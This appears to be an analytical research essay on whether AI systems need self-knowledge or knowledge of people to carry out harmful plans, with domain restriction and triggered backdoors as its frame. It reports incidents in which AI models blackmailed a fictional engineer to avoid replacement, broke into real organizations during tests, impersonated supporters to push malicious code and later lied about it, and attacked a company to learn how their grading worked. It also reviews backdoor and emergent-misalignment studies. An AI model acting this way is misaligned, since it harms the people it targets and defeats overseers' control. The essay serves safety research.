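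Some preset acts could be very harmful without a strategist. The damage may be complete before people can respond, as when the only copy of a hospital's records is erased, or it may continue by itself, as when a dam's gates are opened. A contagious disease would be the worst case, since it spreads without anybody planning it. A biology system might know enough to design one, but it would also need control of a laboratory or a person willing to do the work. If it already controlled an automated laboratory, it might need much less strategic knowledge.

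Harm that depends on keeping something against opposition takes more knowledge of people and institutions. To hold a company's servers for a month, a system has to deal with staff who can disconnect them, and to keep stolen money, it has to deal with banks that can freeze the account. To stop a government from restoring its records, it has to anticipate where officials will look for copies. A system with knowledge of only its own field might succeed with the first act in each case, but it would have little knowledge of how to prevent people from reversing it.

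## Acting harmfully while mistaken about one's own situation

An actor who fires a loaded gun that he thinks is a prop can kill someone. He has to know how to aim and fire, but he is mistaken about his situation and would not have fired if he had known the gun was loaded. In July 2026, several AI agents harmed or tried to harm real organizations while mistaken about something basic in their own situation.

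An adaptive plan seems to need both strategic knowledge and self-knowledge, and the mistakes systems make about their own situation help to distinguish the two. A system could know very well how a company's staff will respond to a break-in, yet be badly wrong about whether it is being tested.

### Scheming and other harmful acts

The best-known case for treating self-knowledge as a precondition of danger concerns scheming. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith uses the word for a model that performs well in training as a way to get power later. He examines three prerequisites:

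1. The model has situational awareness. For Carlsmith this means that it understands that it is a model in training, what the training will reward, and roughly how the world works.
2. It cares about what happens after the current episode, the stretch of behaviour that training scores as a unit.
3. It tries to score well because it expects this to bring more power to itself or to other AI systems.

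Scheming requires some self-knowledge, because the scheme is about the system's own training, but it may not require much. Carlsmith separates general information, such as how machine learning works, from self-locating information, such as which model this is, which laboratory is training it, and when. A model that knew nothing about itself except that it was being trained could in principle still decide that it would do better by scoring well now and pursuing its goals later.

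Carlsmith expects many advanced systems to become situationally aware unless developers actively prevent it. His example is a robot butler, which must know where its body is so it doesn't knock over the plants, what time it is so it can schedule appointments, and what its abilities are so it can judge which jobs to accept. Software assistants that answer email need much of the same knowledge. Coding, patching security flaws and some safety research seem to need less of it, so he thinks developers should explore keeping situational awareness out of systems for such work, though he does not want to rely on their succeeding.

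Ajeya Cotra made a related argument in 2022 about an imagined model called Alex, which learns to "play the training game", doing whatever earns the best score from its human evaluators, including deceiving them. Cold Takes' *Appendices* to her essay consider several remedies, and her objections to them depend on what Alex knows about itself. In one remedy, Alex talks to third-graders while sixth-graders grade its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders grade it, and so on. The trainers hope Alex will learn to be honest with everyone, in case a better-informed judge is watching. Cotra replies that Alex would realize the trainers must run out of better judges, and would act as if the best available ones were always grading it. Alex could not draw that conclusion if it did not know people were training it.

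Neither argument covers all harmful actions. A model can do harm because someone told it to, because training gave it a bad habit, or because it misread the facts. None of these requires a plan that refers to the model itself.

A false belief that everything is simulated can restrain a schemer but lead a well-meaning system to attack a real target. Suppose a schemer gains 10 by attacking a real target and loses 5 if the target is simulated, because its developers catch it. It attacks if it puts the chance that the target is real above one in three. Suppose a well-meaning system gains 1 by finishing a task that requires the attack, whether or not the target is real, but counts harm to a real company as a loss of 20. It attacks if it puts that chance below one in 20.

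### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* followed up a scenario from its safety report on Claude 4. In the set-up, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic tested 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own.

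The plan's strategy is simple, since the model only has to see that the engineer can stop the replacement and would want to keep the affair secret, and the emails supplied the facts. Recognizing itself in the emails gives the model its reason to act. Without that recognition, it would read the replacement as ordinary office news. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and to their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

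Recognizing a threat to an assigned goal requires less self-knowledge than recognizing a threat of replacement. If someone plans to cancel the project a system is working on, the system only has to recognize that this person is an obstacle to its goal.

The researchers also compared runs in which Claude Opus 4 said the scenario was real with runs in which it said the scenario was a test. It blackmailed the engineer more often when it said the scenario was real. The engineer did not exist, so the model was wrong about its situation in those runs, but it still worked out whom to threaten and with what. The comparison can't establish that the belief caused the blackmail, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs. Whatever led the model to call the scenario real in some runs may also have made it more likely to blackmail.

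### Real companies taken for simulated ones

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that three of the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Each model was taking a test of hacking skill in which it had to find a secret string, called a flag, on another machine. Its instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left the internet reachable. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access. None of the models was waiting for a trigger, nor were the models in the other incidents that summer.

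| Model | What it concluded about its target | What it did next | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Eventually, in every run, that the target was real | Continued | Login credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | That the target was simulated, after first considering that it might be real | Continued | The credentials of a security company and access to more of its systems |
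| An internal research model (one run) | Late in the run, that the target was real | Stopped | Access to one company's application |

Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it in a public registry where programmers download code. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers around it gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment. The year was correct, but the model presumably expected an earlier one because its training data ended before then. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and when automated scanners began installing it, the model took them for scripted parts of the test.

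The mistake did not make the model any less competent. It needed an account to publish the package, and after trying several ways of getting one and failing, it backtracked and found another way. A registration form works the same way whether or not the system filling it in believes the form is real. Most technical steps are like this, so a system can carry them out, notice failures and recover while mistaken about its situation.

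The intrusions required hardly any knowledge of people. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Mythos 5 did not know the security company existed until the company's scanner ran the package.

The error about the date also matters for triggers. If Mythos 5 had had a rule to defect once it judged that the year was really 2026, it would not have defected, even though it had read the correct year. A rule to defect on seeing the factors of RSA-2048 would not depend on such a judgement, because the factors can be checked by multiplying them, even in a simulation.

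Anthropic reports no evidence that any of the models pursued a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for Mythos 5, although it had seen the danger and reasoned it away. It fits Opus 4.7 less well. According to Anthropic's summary, the models that recognized a real system and kept going assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. The research model that stopped was the newest of the three. Anthropic hopes this reflects progress but warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents.

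### Real developers taken for part of a test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case that required far more knowledge of people. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, which it deliberately gave internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations without AISI's approval. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. So Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent).

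In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. According to The Record, it timed the false endorsements to look like independent feedback. When another user publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent claimed to have included it by accident.

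This took some understanding of how people come to trust a stranger's work. Several supporters who seem unconnected are more persuasive than one, but they stop seeming unconnected if they all arrive at once. The attempt still failed because the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

The agent's beliefs are less clear. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning about GitHub, the site that hosted the project: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Yet the agent apparently concluded that the developers belonged to the test. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

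If the agent did mistake real developers for characters in an exercise, it applied its strategic knowledge competently while being wrong about its own situation. This is possible because it would predict the same reaction to three endorsements from a real maintainer as from a realistic imitation.

Mythos 5 also drew opposite conclusions from the same clue, the year 2026. It decided that the year was fake in Anthropic's test and probably genuine in AISI's, yet it tried to spread malicious code in both. Its conclusion about the date did not determine whether it attacked in these two runs, though two runs are too few to establish a rule.

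In AISI's test, the agent's aim of solving the challenge came from its assigned task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led it to believe wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted scope. This error explains only some of the behaviour, since in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond that scope.

In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models do. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Using simulations protects bystanders but makes the result harder to interpret. The measured rate could overstate how often the model would attack in real use, because a model that recognizes a simulation has less reason to hold back. It could also understate it if the model behaves better when it suspects that someone is watching.

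### A false belief about the grading

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, knew that their target was real. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining these agents' reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Cotra, who had imagined Alex four years earlier, works at METR, as does Wijk. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

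The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each had to obtain a flag by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve that way. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified flaws. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had set up no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

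Instead, the agents spent days trying to find out how the grading worked, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for clues there. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the grading program or information about it as a reason.

These agents' motive came from what they knew about their own situation, combined with a mistake about the grading. They correctly understood that they were AI agents taking a test, that each had a limited budget, and that each would stop once it submitted an answer. They would have had no reason to attack if they hadn't thought somebody was grading them, or if they had understood the grading accurately.

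Cotra suggested in 2022 that Alex might alter the record of its actions before its evaluators read it. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in altering their own records this way. This resembles Cotra's training game more than scheming in Carlsmith's sense, because the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues report is about passing the current task and helping other agents pass theirs, not about gaining power afterwards.

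The agents also did not think that anyone had authorized the attack. The investigators found many statements by agents that it was outside the task, and no case where an agent decided it was intended. One agent acknowledged that it was outside the task but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were taking part. In about 1,300 transcripts, three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

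The agents made little use of what they knew about people. One asked the others for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed, although the group was breaking into a company at the time. Some agents also misread how people responded. After Hugging Face cut off access, one apparently thought the resulting error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. A system without strategic knowledge would probably mistake people's actions for technical faults all the time.

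The attack gave the agents access to private database records and code, but not to what they were looking for. During the period the investigators studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the grading. The investigators' counts are approximate because they left most of the reading to other AI agents, whose judgement they found unreliable. One of these reviewing agents described a plainly deceptive act so mildly that its account was misleading.

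### Mistaken self-knowledge and missing self-knowledge

Mythos 5 could wrongly conclude that it was in a simulation only because it knew that people test AI systems in simulations. All the models in these incidents knew a lot about themselves, even where they applied that knowledge badly. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a system can do harm with an inaccurate picture of itself, but weaker evidence about a system with no picture of itself at all. Such a system might lack a reason to act, a sense of its own abilities, or any idea that someone could stop it.

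Whether a system that is mistaken about its own situation lacks a reason to act harmfully depends on its aim. A system that wants to avoid replacement, improve its score or outlast its training must know something about itself, because the aim refers to it. In Anthropic's and AISI's tests, the task gave the system its aim, which was to find a flag. Training could build a similar aim into a triggered system, such as taking control of every server it can reach once it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Pursuing that aim would not require the system to know that it is an AI.

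Trial and error can partly replace knowledge of one's own abilities. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one, and it didn't need an accurate estimate beforehand of which ones it could break into. Trial and error works less well with people. In AISI's test, a stranger's suspicion exposed the agent.

Missing self-knowledge could also make a system more dangerous. Anthropic's research model stopped because it worked out that its target was real. A domain-restricted AI with no concept of tests and deployment could not have reasoned this way, so withholding that concept may remove a reason to stop without reducing the ability to do damage. How much protection would be lost is uncertain, since Opus 4.7 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew their targets were real and continued. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would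 probably have kept its models off the internet, and a system can follow a list of permitted targets without self-knowledge. But the ExploitGym instructions clearly stated which flaw each agent could use, and the agents looked for ways around those limits.

These results don't show how a system without strategic knowledge would fare, because the models tested were general-purpose and knew a lot about people and institutions, even when a task required little of that knowledge. The models succeeded mostly against computer systems that nobody was watching closely. The most elaborate attempt to get a particular person's agreement failed, even though the model involved knew a good deal about how people build trust.

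The incidents were also short. The AISI incident lasted four days, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three. On 12 July, many of the agents involved in that attack stopped running at the same moment, including all of its main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, though they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. They saw no agent discuss such a stoppage beforehand. The attack became much weaker, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. To keep control of something for months, a system would have to expect such interruptions and prepare for them. It could hardly do so without knowing that it is a program that people can switch off.

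## Where a triggered system could get the strategic knowledge it lacks

The agents that broke into real companies in July 2026 had learned about people from text that people wrote. If developers built a system without that understanding, it could still carry out a preset act when it saw its trigger, but it would need strategic knowledge to carry out an adaptive plan. The developers might have failed to keep that knowledge out, or somebody might have stored a finished plan in the system. Documents, tools or people might also supply the knowledge after the trigger appeared, or the system might infer it from the data its developers permitted. Domain restriction protects well against some of these possibilities but hardly at all against others.

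### Knowledge already in the model

If a model already has strategic knowledge, the trigger only has to change what the model uses it for. Several experiments show that a trigger can elicit behaviour that nobody trained the model to produce.

Dubiński and colleagues build on *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper by Jan Betley and co-workers on models trained to write insecure code. According to Dubiński's team, the models also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment* included one case, Evil Numbers, in which the wider misbehaviour depended on the context.

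In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026), an independent researcher, trained three open models on bad medical advice with a trigger in every example. Each request ended by asking for a reply inside start and end tags, and the training data contained no good advice. Saxena then asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would do as world leader, 50 times each. Without the request for tags, at most 1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. With it, between 12.2 and 22.8 per cent were, depending on the model. The medical examples didn't teach the models how a malicious ruler talks, so the models probably knew that already.

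The trigger still worked when reworded, though less often. One model gave misaligned answers 21.8 per cent of the time after the original request for tags and 10 to 11 per cent of the time after rephrased requests. In some subjects, it also gave misaligned answers without the trigger. When Saxena used risky financial advice instead, the same model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time with the trigger and 16 per cent without it. At the 16 per cent rate, testers who read ten answers given without the trigger would have an 83 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that a trained behaviour tends to spread further when its training context evokes a character close to the model's usual one.

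*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Betley and others, reports a stranger case. Dubiński and colleagues describe the experiment and partly repeat it. The training data contained 90 questions that asked for answers in an unusual format, and the answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The other 3,000 examples were harmless and did not use the format. After training, GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When a question asked for the unusual format, the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

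Ninety answers about composers and similar topics don't show how Hitler would respond to questions on other subjects. GPT-4.1 could work that out because it had read a great deal of history. A model that knew only mathematics would have learned 90 unconnected answers and a formatting rule. Restricting a model's knowledge to one domain is therefore quite effective here, because a trigger can't elicit knowledge the model doesn't have.

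These experiments measured what models said in short answers. A model that starts to talk like a dictator may be more inclined to seek power, but the trigger hasn't made it better at gaining power. The change in behaviour may also be narrower than it looks. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines a model with an inductive backdoor, in which the model extends what it learned to cases that training did not include. Only two features of the model's internal activity consistently controlled its biased behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel. The trigger had given this model a prejudice about one subject but had not made it generally harmful.

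How developers remove the knowledge also matters. They can leave it out of the training data, or they can let a model learn it and then train the model not to use it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared the two approaches for knowledge related to biological weapons. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles restored much of the knowledge that a model had learned and then suppressed, but it had no such effect on models that had never learned it. A developer who relies on a system's ignorance of people would presumably also do better to leave that knowledge out of the training data.

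### A plan stored in advance

A system can follow a plan without understanding why it works. Somebody who knows an organization well could write out the steps: send this message to this address, wait two days, then change this setting. In *Sleeper Agents*, the distilled models likewise learned behaviour that an earlier model had reasoned out, though that behaviour was much simpler than a plan of many steps.

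Domain restriction does little to keep such a plan out. A filter that removes text about people might catch the wording of the message, but a list of addresses, delays and settings looks like technical data. But the restriction does stop the system from repairing the plan when it no longer fits the situation.

A plan of this kind would start to go out of date as soon as its author finished it. Suppose it relies on 12 facts about a company. Four concern particular people, such as who approves requests for access, and each has a 15 per cent chance of changing in a year. Four concern software and passwords, at 30 per cent each. The last four concern general habits, such as paying suppliers monthly, at 3 per cent each. If the changes are independent, the chance that all 12 facts still hold is

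0.85⁴ × 0.70⁴ × 0.97⁴ ≈ 11 per cent

after one year, and about 0.1 per cent after three. A plan that relied only on the four general habits would have a 69 per cent chance of still being sound after three years. But general habits don't tell a system which account to use or whom to write to.

Some changes stop the plan outright, such as an expired password or a software update that removes the flaw a step depends on. Others are harder for the system to notice. If the manager who approves requests has left, her address may still accept messages for months, and the system will wait for an answer that never comes. If the company now requires a second signature, the first approval will arrive as planned but will no longer be enough. A merger or a new law could change several facts at once. A system with strategic knowledge would look for the manager's successor or ask who else had to sign, but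 one with only the list of steps would move on to the next step.

The factors of RSA-2048 make a particularly poor trigger for a stored plan. They may not appear for decades, by which time few of the people and little of the software would be the same. Their publication would also change the conditions the plan relies on, because organizations that still used 2048-bit RSA would hurry to replace it and their security staff would be unusually alert. A rumour alone had some of this effect in November 2026. The plan's author might foresee the confusion and take advantage of it, since staff would be expecting unusual requests, but would have to guess years ahead what form those requests would take.

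The author could also write alternatives into the plan. If people might respond in any of three ways at each of 10 points, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible courses of events, and few authors would prepare for all of them. General rules, such as "If the first person refuses, find somebody else with the same authority," take up much less space. But to follow that rule, the system has to recognize a polite refusal and work out who has authority, which is the strategic knowledge it was supposed to lack.

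A plan stays usable longer when it targets machines than when it targets people. A factory may run the same pumps with the same controls for 30 years, so a stored sequence of pump settings could remain dangerous long after the staff has changed.

### Help that arrives after the trigger

Whoever wrote a stored plan could avoid much of this trouble by sending new instructions when the system needs them. Any system that reads documents, uses tools or talks to people can receive knowledge this way, even if its developers left that knowledge out of its training.

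O'Brien and colleagues tested how far that undermines a restriction on training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might relate to biological weapons, and their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4 per cent of those in the main training stage. The models trained on the remaining documents did about as well as chance on related questions when they had to answer without seeing a list of options.

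The team then had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so the filtered models could still use knowledge they lacked when it was given to them.

This filter removed technical rather than strategic knowledge, so the result is limited evidence about plans that involve people. Finding a stated fact in an abstract is much easier than predicting how somebody will react. The filtered models were also trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, so they could interpret a passage written for people. A system trained only on mathematics might not understand an email well enough to learn anything from it.

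Workplace documents contain a lot of strategic knowledge. A staff directory shows who reports to whom, a procedures manual lists who can approve a payment and when someone must confirm it by phone, and incident reports describe how staff reacted to earlier incidents. A system with access to these documents could look up many of the details missing from its plan.

A triggered system would still need some background knowledge to recognize which information was useful. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the emails revealed the engineer's affair, but the model already understood why someone would want to hide it. A domain-restricted AI could read the same emails and find nothing useful, just as a person who knew no chemistry might read the labels on two products without realizing that they should never be mixed.

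O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with search tools adds little danger when dangerous information is easy to find by searching, because a person who wanted it could search without the model's help. This is a sensible point about human misuse, but it doesn't apply to a triggered system acting alone, because the system itself lacks the information.

A search tool also helps only if the system knows what to search for. A system that runs pumps, with no idea that people might intervene, would have no reason to look up who can disconnect it. An adviser could raise that question as well as answer it. The adviser might be the person who planted the trigger, an employee who saw no harm in explaining how the office works, or a general-purpose AI model that the system can reach over a network. An adviser can also correct the plan as circumstances change, which a document written in advance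 cannot do.

Human advisers are slow. If a plan involves 200 judgements about people and a person needs 10 minutes for each, the advice takes more than 33 hours, and every exchange leaves a record that investigators might find. A general-purpose model could answer all 200 questions in minutes. Restricting a system's strategic knowledge therefore does little to limit it if it has free access to an unrestricted model and can describe its problem and follow the reply.

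The message that triggers the system could also contain strategic advice. Along with the factors of RSA-2048, it could include an aim, a list of people to contact and how each is likely to respond. The system would then only need to understand the briefing and carry it out, and how well it dealt with people would depend mostly on how much the sender knew.

Restricting what a system learns in training doesn't stop such a message, so developers would have to control what the system reads and whom it can contact. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a database of sensitive knowledge and open it only to trusted users. A designer could also decide which documents about staff a system may open. Domain restriction helps indirectly by making unusual requests easier to spot. A request for the staff directory would stand out if it came from a pump controller, but not if it came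 from an office assistant that looks up people all day.

### Inference from permitted data

A model can learn a fact that was left out of its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and five cities identified only by code names such as "City 50337". The well-known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. It usually takes three distances to locate a place, and one only puts it somewhere on a circle, so the model had to combine information from separate examples. When asked which city a code name stood for, it answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. It could also often pick out the local food.

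In another task, the models trained on single flips of biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time with 90 per cent confidence. The researchers could tell which of the two coins a model had trained on from the probabilities it stated in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all 8 with GPT-4.

The models did badly on some harder tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that models of the time could make such inferences where safety was at stake. Those models are now out of date. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability improves with scale. In the Hitler experiment, a year and a half later, a newer model made a related inference from 90 answers, whereas GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 examples for each city. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to measure progress,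 but the experiment shows that scattered clues can change how a model behaves as well as what it can state.

Clues in a prompt seem to have been less useful than clues in training. When the researchers included up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, it essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins. They didn't let it reason step by step, as current models routinely do, so this is weak evidence that a newer system couldn't infer an organization's habits from correspondence in the prompt.

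In the city task, the model succeeded because it had already read about Paris, so it could recognize the city from a set of distances and then name a dish. A domain-restricted AI might work out the position of City 50337 equally well without knowing that people live there. Domain restriction therefore limits what a system can do with this kind of inference.

It protects less against inferences like the one in the coin task, where the model learned a tendency from many cases and needed hardly any background knowledge. Data that people produce can reveal their tendencies too. Kumar and Garrabrant raised this worry when they argued for avoiding human models.

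Suppose a system writes mathematical proofs and learns from records of which proofs human reviewers accepted. The reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors in short arguments but only 60 per cent in long calculations. About 32 flawed proofs of each kind would usually be enough to reveal the difference, if the records show which accepted proofs later turned out to be wrong. The system could then place a false step in a long calculation, where reviewers are more likely to miss it, even if it had no concept of a reviewer or a person.

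That is strategic knowledge, but very narrow. The system can learn from the records which errors get through, but not what reviewers do when they find one, unless the records also include that, for example by showing that reviewers asked for a second opinion. A record of verdicts on proofs would not show how the same people respond to flattery or who can cut the system's power supply. Such an inference may help a system carry out a preset act, such as slipping an error past a check, much more than it helps with a long plan.

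### Models trained on restricted text

Researchers have recently trained several models on restricted text, although none of these projects tried to remove knowledge of people in general.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the training data. Their filter flagged about 9 per cent of the main dataset, including fiction about evil machines, and they replaced the flagged text with more of the remaining text. The models trained on the filtered data still had some basic knowledge about AI. The team then gave them thousands of short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned choice. In one, an AI system designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the system's own values.

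A model trained on unfiltered text made the misaligned choice in 45 per cent of scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources, and the filtered model did so in 31 per cent. For scenarios drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40 and 22 per cent. Picking at random would give 50 per cent, so even the unfiltered model did not strongly favour misaligned choices. Each scenario described the situation and spelled out both options, so it tested which option a model was inclined to choose, not whether it could think of the harmful one or carry it out. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic tests.

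Adding text reduced misaligned choices more than removing it did. The team left the original data unfiltered and added invented documents about AI systems that behaved well, which made up about 1 per cent of the training data. Misaligned choices fell to 9 per cent for the article scenarios and 6 per cent for the textbook ones. Keeping a system ignorant of AI may therefore not be the best way to make it choose well.

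Other projects train models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM, and tests several for knowledge that leaked in from after their cutoff dates. For 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, the test measures how probable a description of each event is under each model and whether the model can answer a question about it. Descriptions became less probable from around each model's cutoff, as expected if later text was mostly absent from the training data.

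A model's failure to recall later events is informative only if it can recall earlier ones, because a model that remembers little of anything would also seem free of later knowledge. Errors in sorting the training books by date can also let later knowledge in. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff, used another language model to classify books by date, and a modern commentary filed with an old text could bring modern knowledge with it.

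A model trained only on text from before 1914 would know nothing about computers, so it would not know that it was an AI. It would still have most of the strategic knowledge of a model trained on recent text, because the older text includes Machiavelli, diplomats' memoirs, accounts of fraud trials and many novels about ambition.

| What developers leave out | Self-knowledge that remains | Strategic knowledge that remains |
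|---|---|---|
| Most text about AI | Basic facts about AI | Nearly all of it |
| Text related to biological weapons | Whatever ordinary web text provides | Nearly all of it |
| All text after 1913 | None, unless later text slips in | How people and institutions behaved up to 1913 |
| Everything except mathematics and engineering | Some, if the engineering includes AI | Traces in data that people made |

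Only the last row describes a fully domain-restricted AI, and that restriction also reduces usefulness the most. The filters researchers have tried did little harm to performance because they removed subjects that most tasks don't involve. Tice and colleagues report an average score of 0.48 on seven standard tests for the filtered model, against 0.49 for the unfiltered one. Each model was trained only once, so a difference that small could be chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated subjects. Neither result suggests that developers could remove knowledge of people with so little loss. They would have to leave out most news, history, law and fiction, and a system trained on what remained might not understand an instruction to send a polite reminder.

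A system that searches for proofs or designs turbine blades could do without most knowledge of people, especially if specialists write its instructions in a formal language, but one that answers letters or manages a building site could not. Filtering may also make a system less safe. Tice and colleagues point out that their filtered model was trained on almost no examples of AI systems facing high-stakes choices, so it probably lacked knowledge of the reasons against a harmful act as well as of the act itself.

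### What to withhold and what to measure

A designer who wants to keep a system from carrying out an adaptive plan should worry more about strategic knowledge than about self-knowledge, partly because self-knowledge is easy to restore. The 12-word sentence "You are a computer program, and the staff can switch you off" gives a system much of the self-knowledge that such a plan requires, but no short sentence could convey how the staff are likely to behave when something goes wrong. Instructions and ordinary use also tend to reveal to a system what it is, even if its training data did not.

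It is hard to withhold general knowledge of people from a system that works with them, but a designer can often withhold specific details. Few systems need the names of the people who oversee them, the procedures for shutting them down or the reports on earlier incidents. Designers should also be careful with records of human verdicts, which can show which errors people miss. In some kinds of training, a program that checks proofs mechanically can replace the human reviewer, and its verdicts would not reveal this. A restricted system should also have no open connection to a general-purpose model.

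Testing self-knowledge alone could badly mislead a developer. A model trained on text up to 1913 would fail any quiz about AI but might still be good at handling people. A mathematics system could answer correctly that it is an AI, because its instructions contain that fact, and still be very bad at making plans that account for other people.

To test for strategic knowledge directly, testers could put the system in a simulated organization and give it a harmless aim that some staff oppose, such as moving a weekly meeting and keeping it moved for a month. They could score whether it found out who decides, predicted how that person would respond, changed its approach after a refusal and noticed when somebody quietly moved the meeting back. For each prediction, they could offer four possible responses, so guessing would average 25 per cent. Over 200 predictions, a score above about 31 per cent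 would be unlikely to be luck.

Testing the system under different conditions would help show where its knowledge comes from. It could work first without documents, then with a staff directory and a procedures manual, and finally with a general-purpose model to advise it. If it failed without the documents but succeeded with them, its training would have kept out specific facts but not the ability to use them, and developers would have to guard the documents. If it succeeded only with the adviser, cutting off its access to the adviser would matter most. If it succeeded without any help, restricting its training would have failed to keep the knowledge out.

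Testers would also need a comparison task of similar length with no people in it, such as keeping a simulated cooling system running while parts of it break. Otherwise they might mistake general weakness for ignorance of one subject, an error that *A Language Model from 1913* warns about. A system that repaired the cooling system but could not keep the meeting moved would be what domain restriction is meant to produce. Developers would have to repeat the test whenever they gave the system a new tool or new documents, because the old score would no longer describe what it could do.
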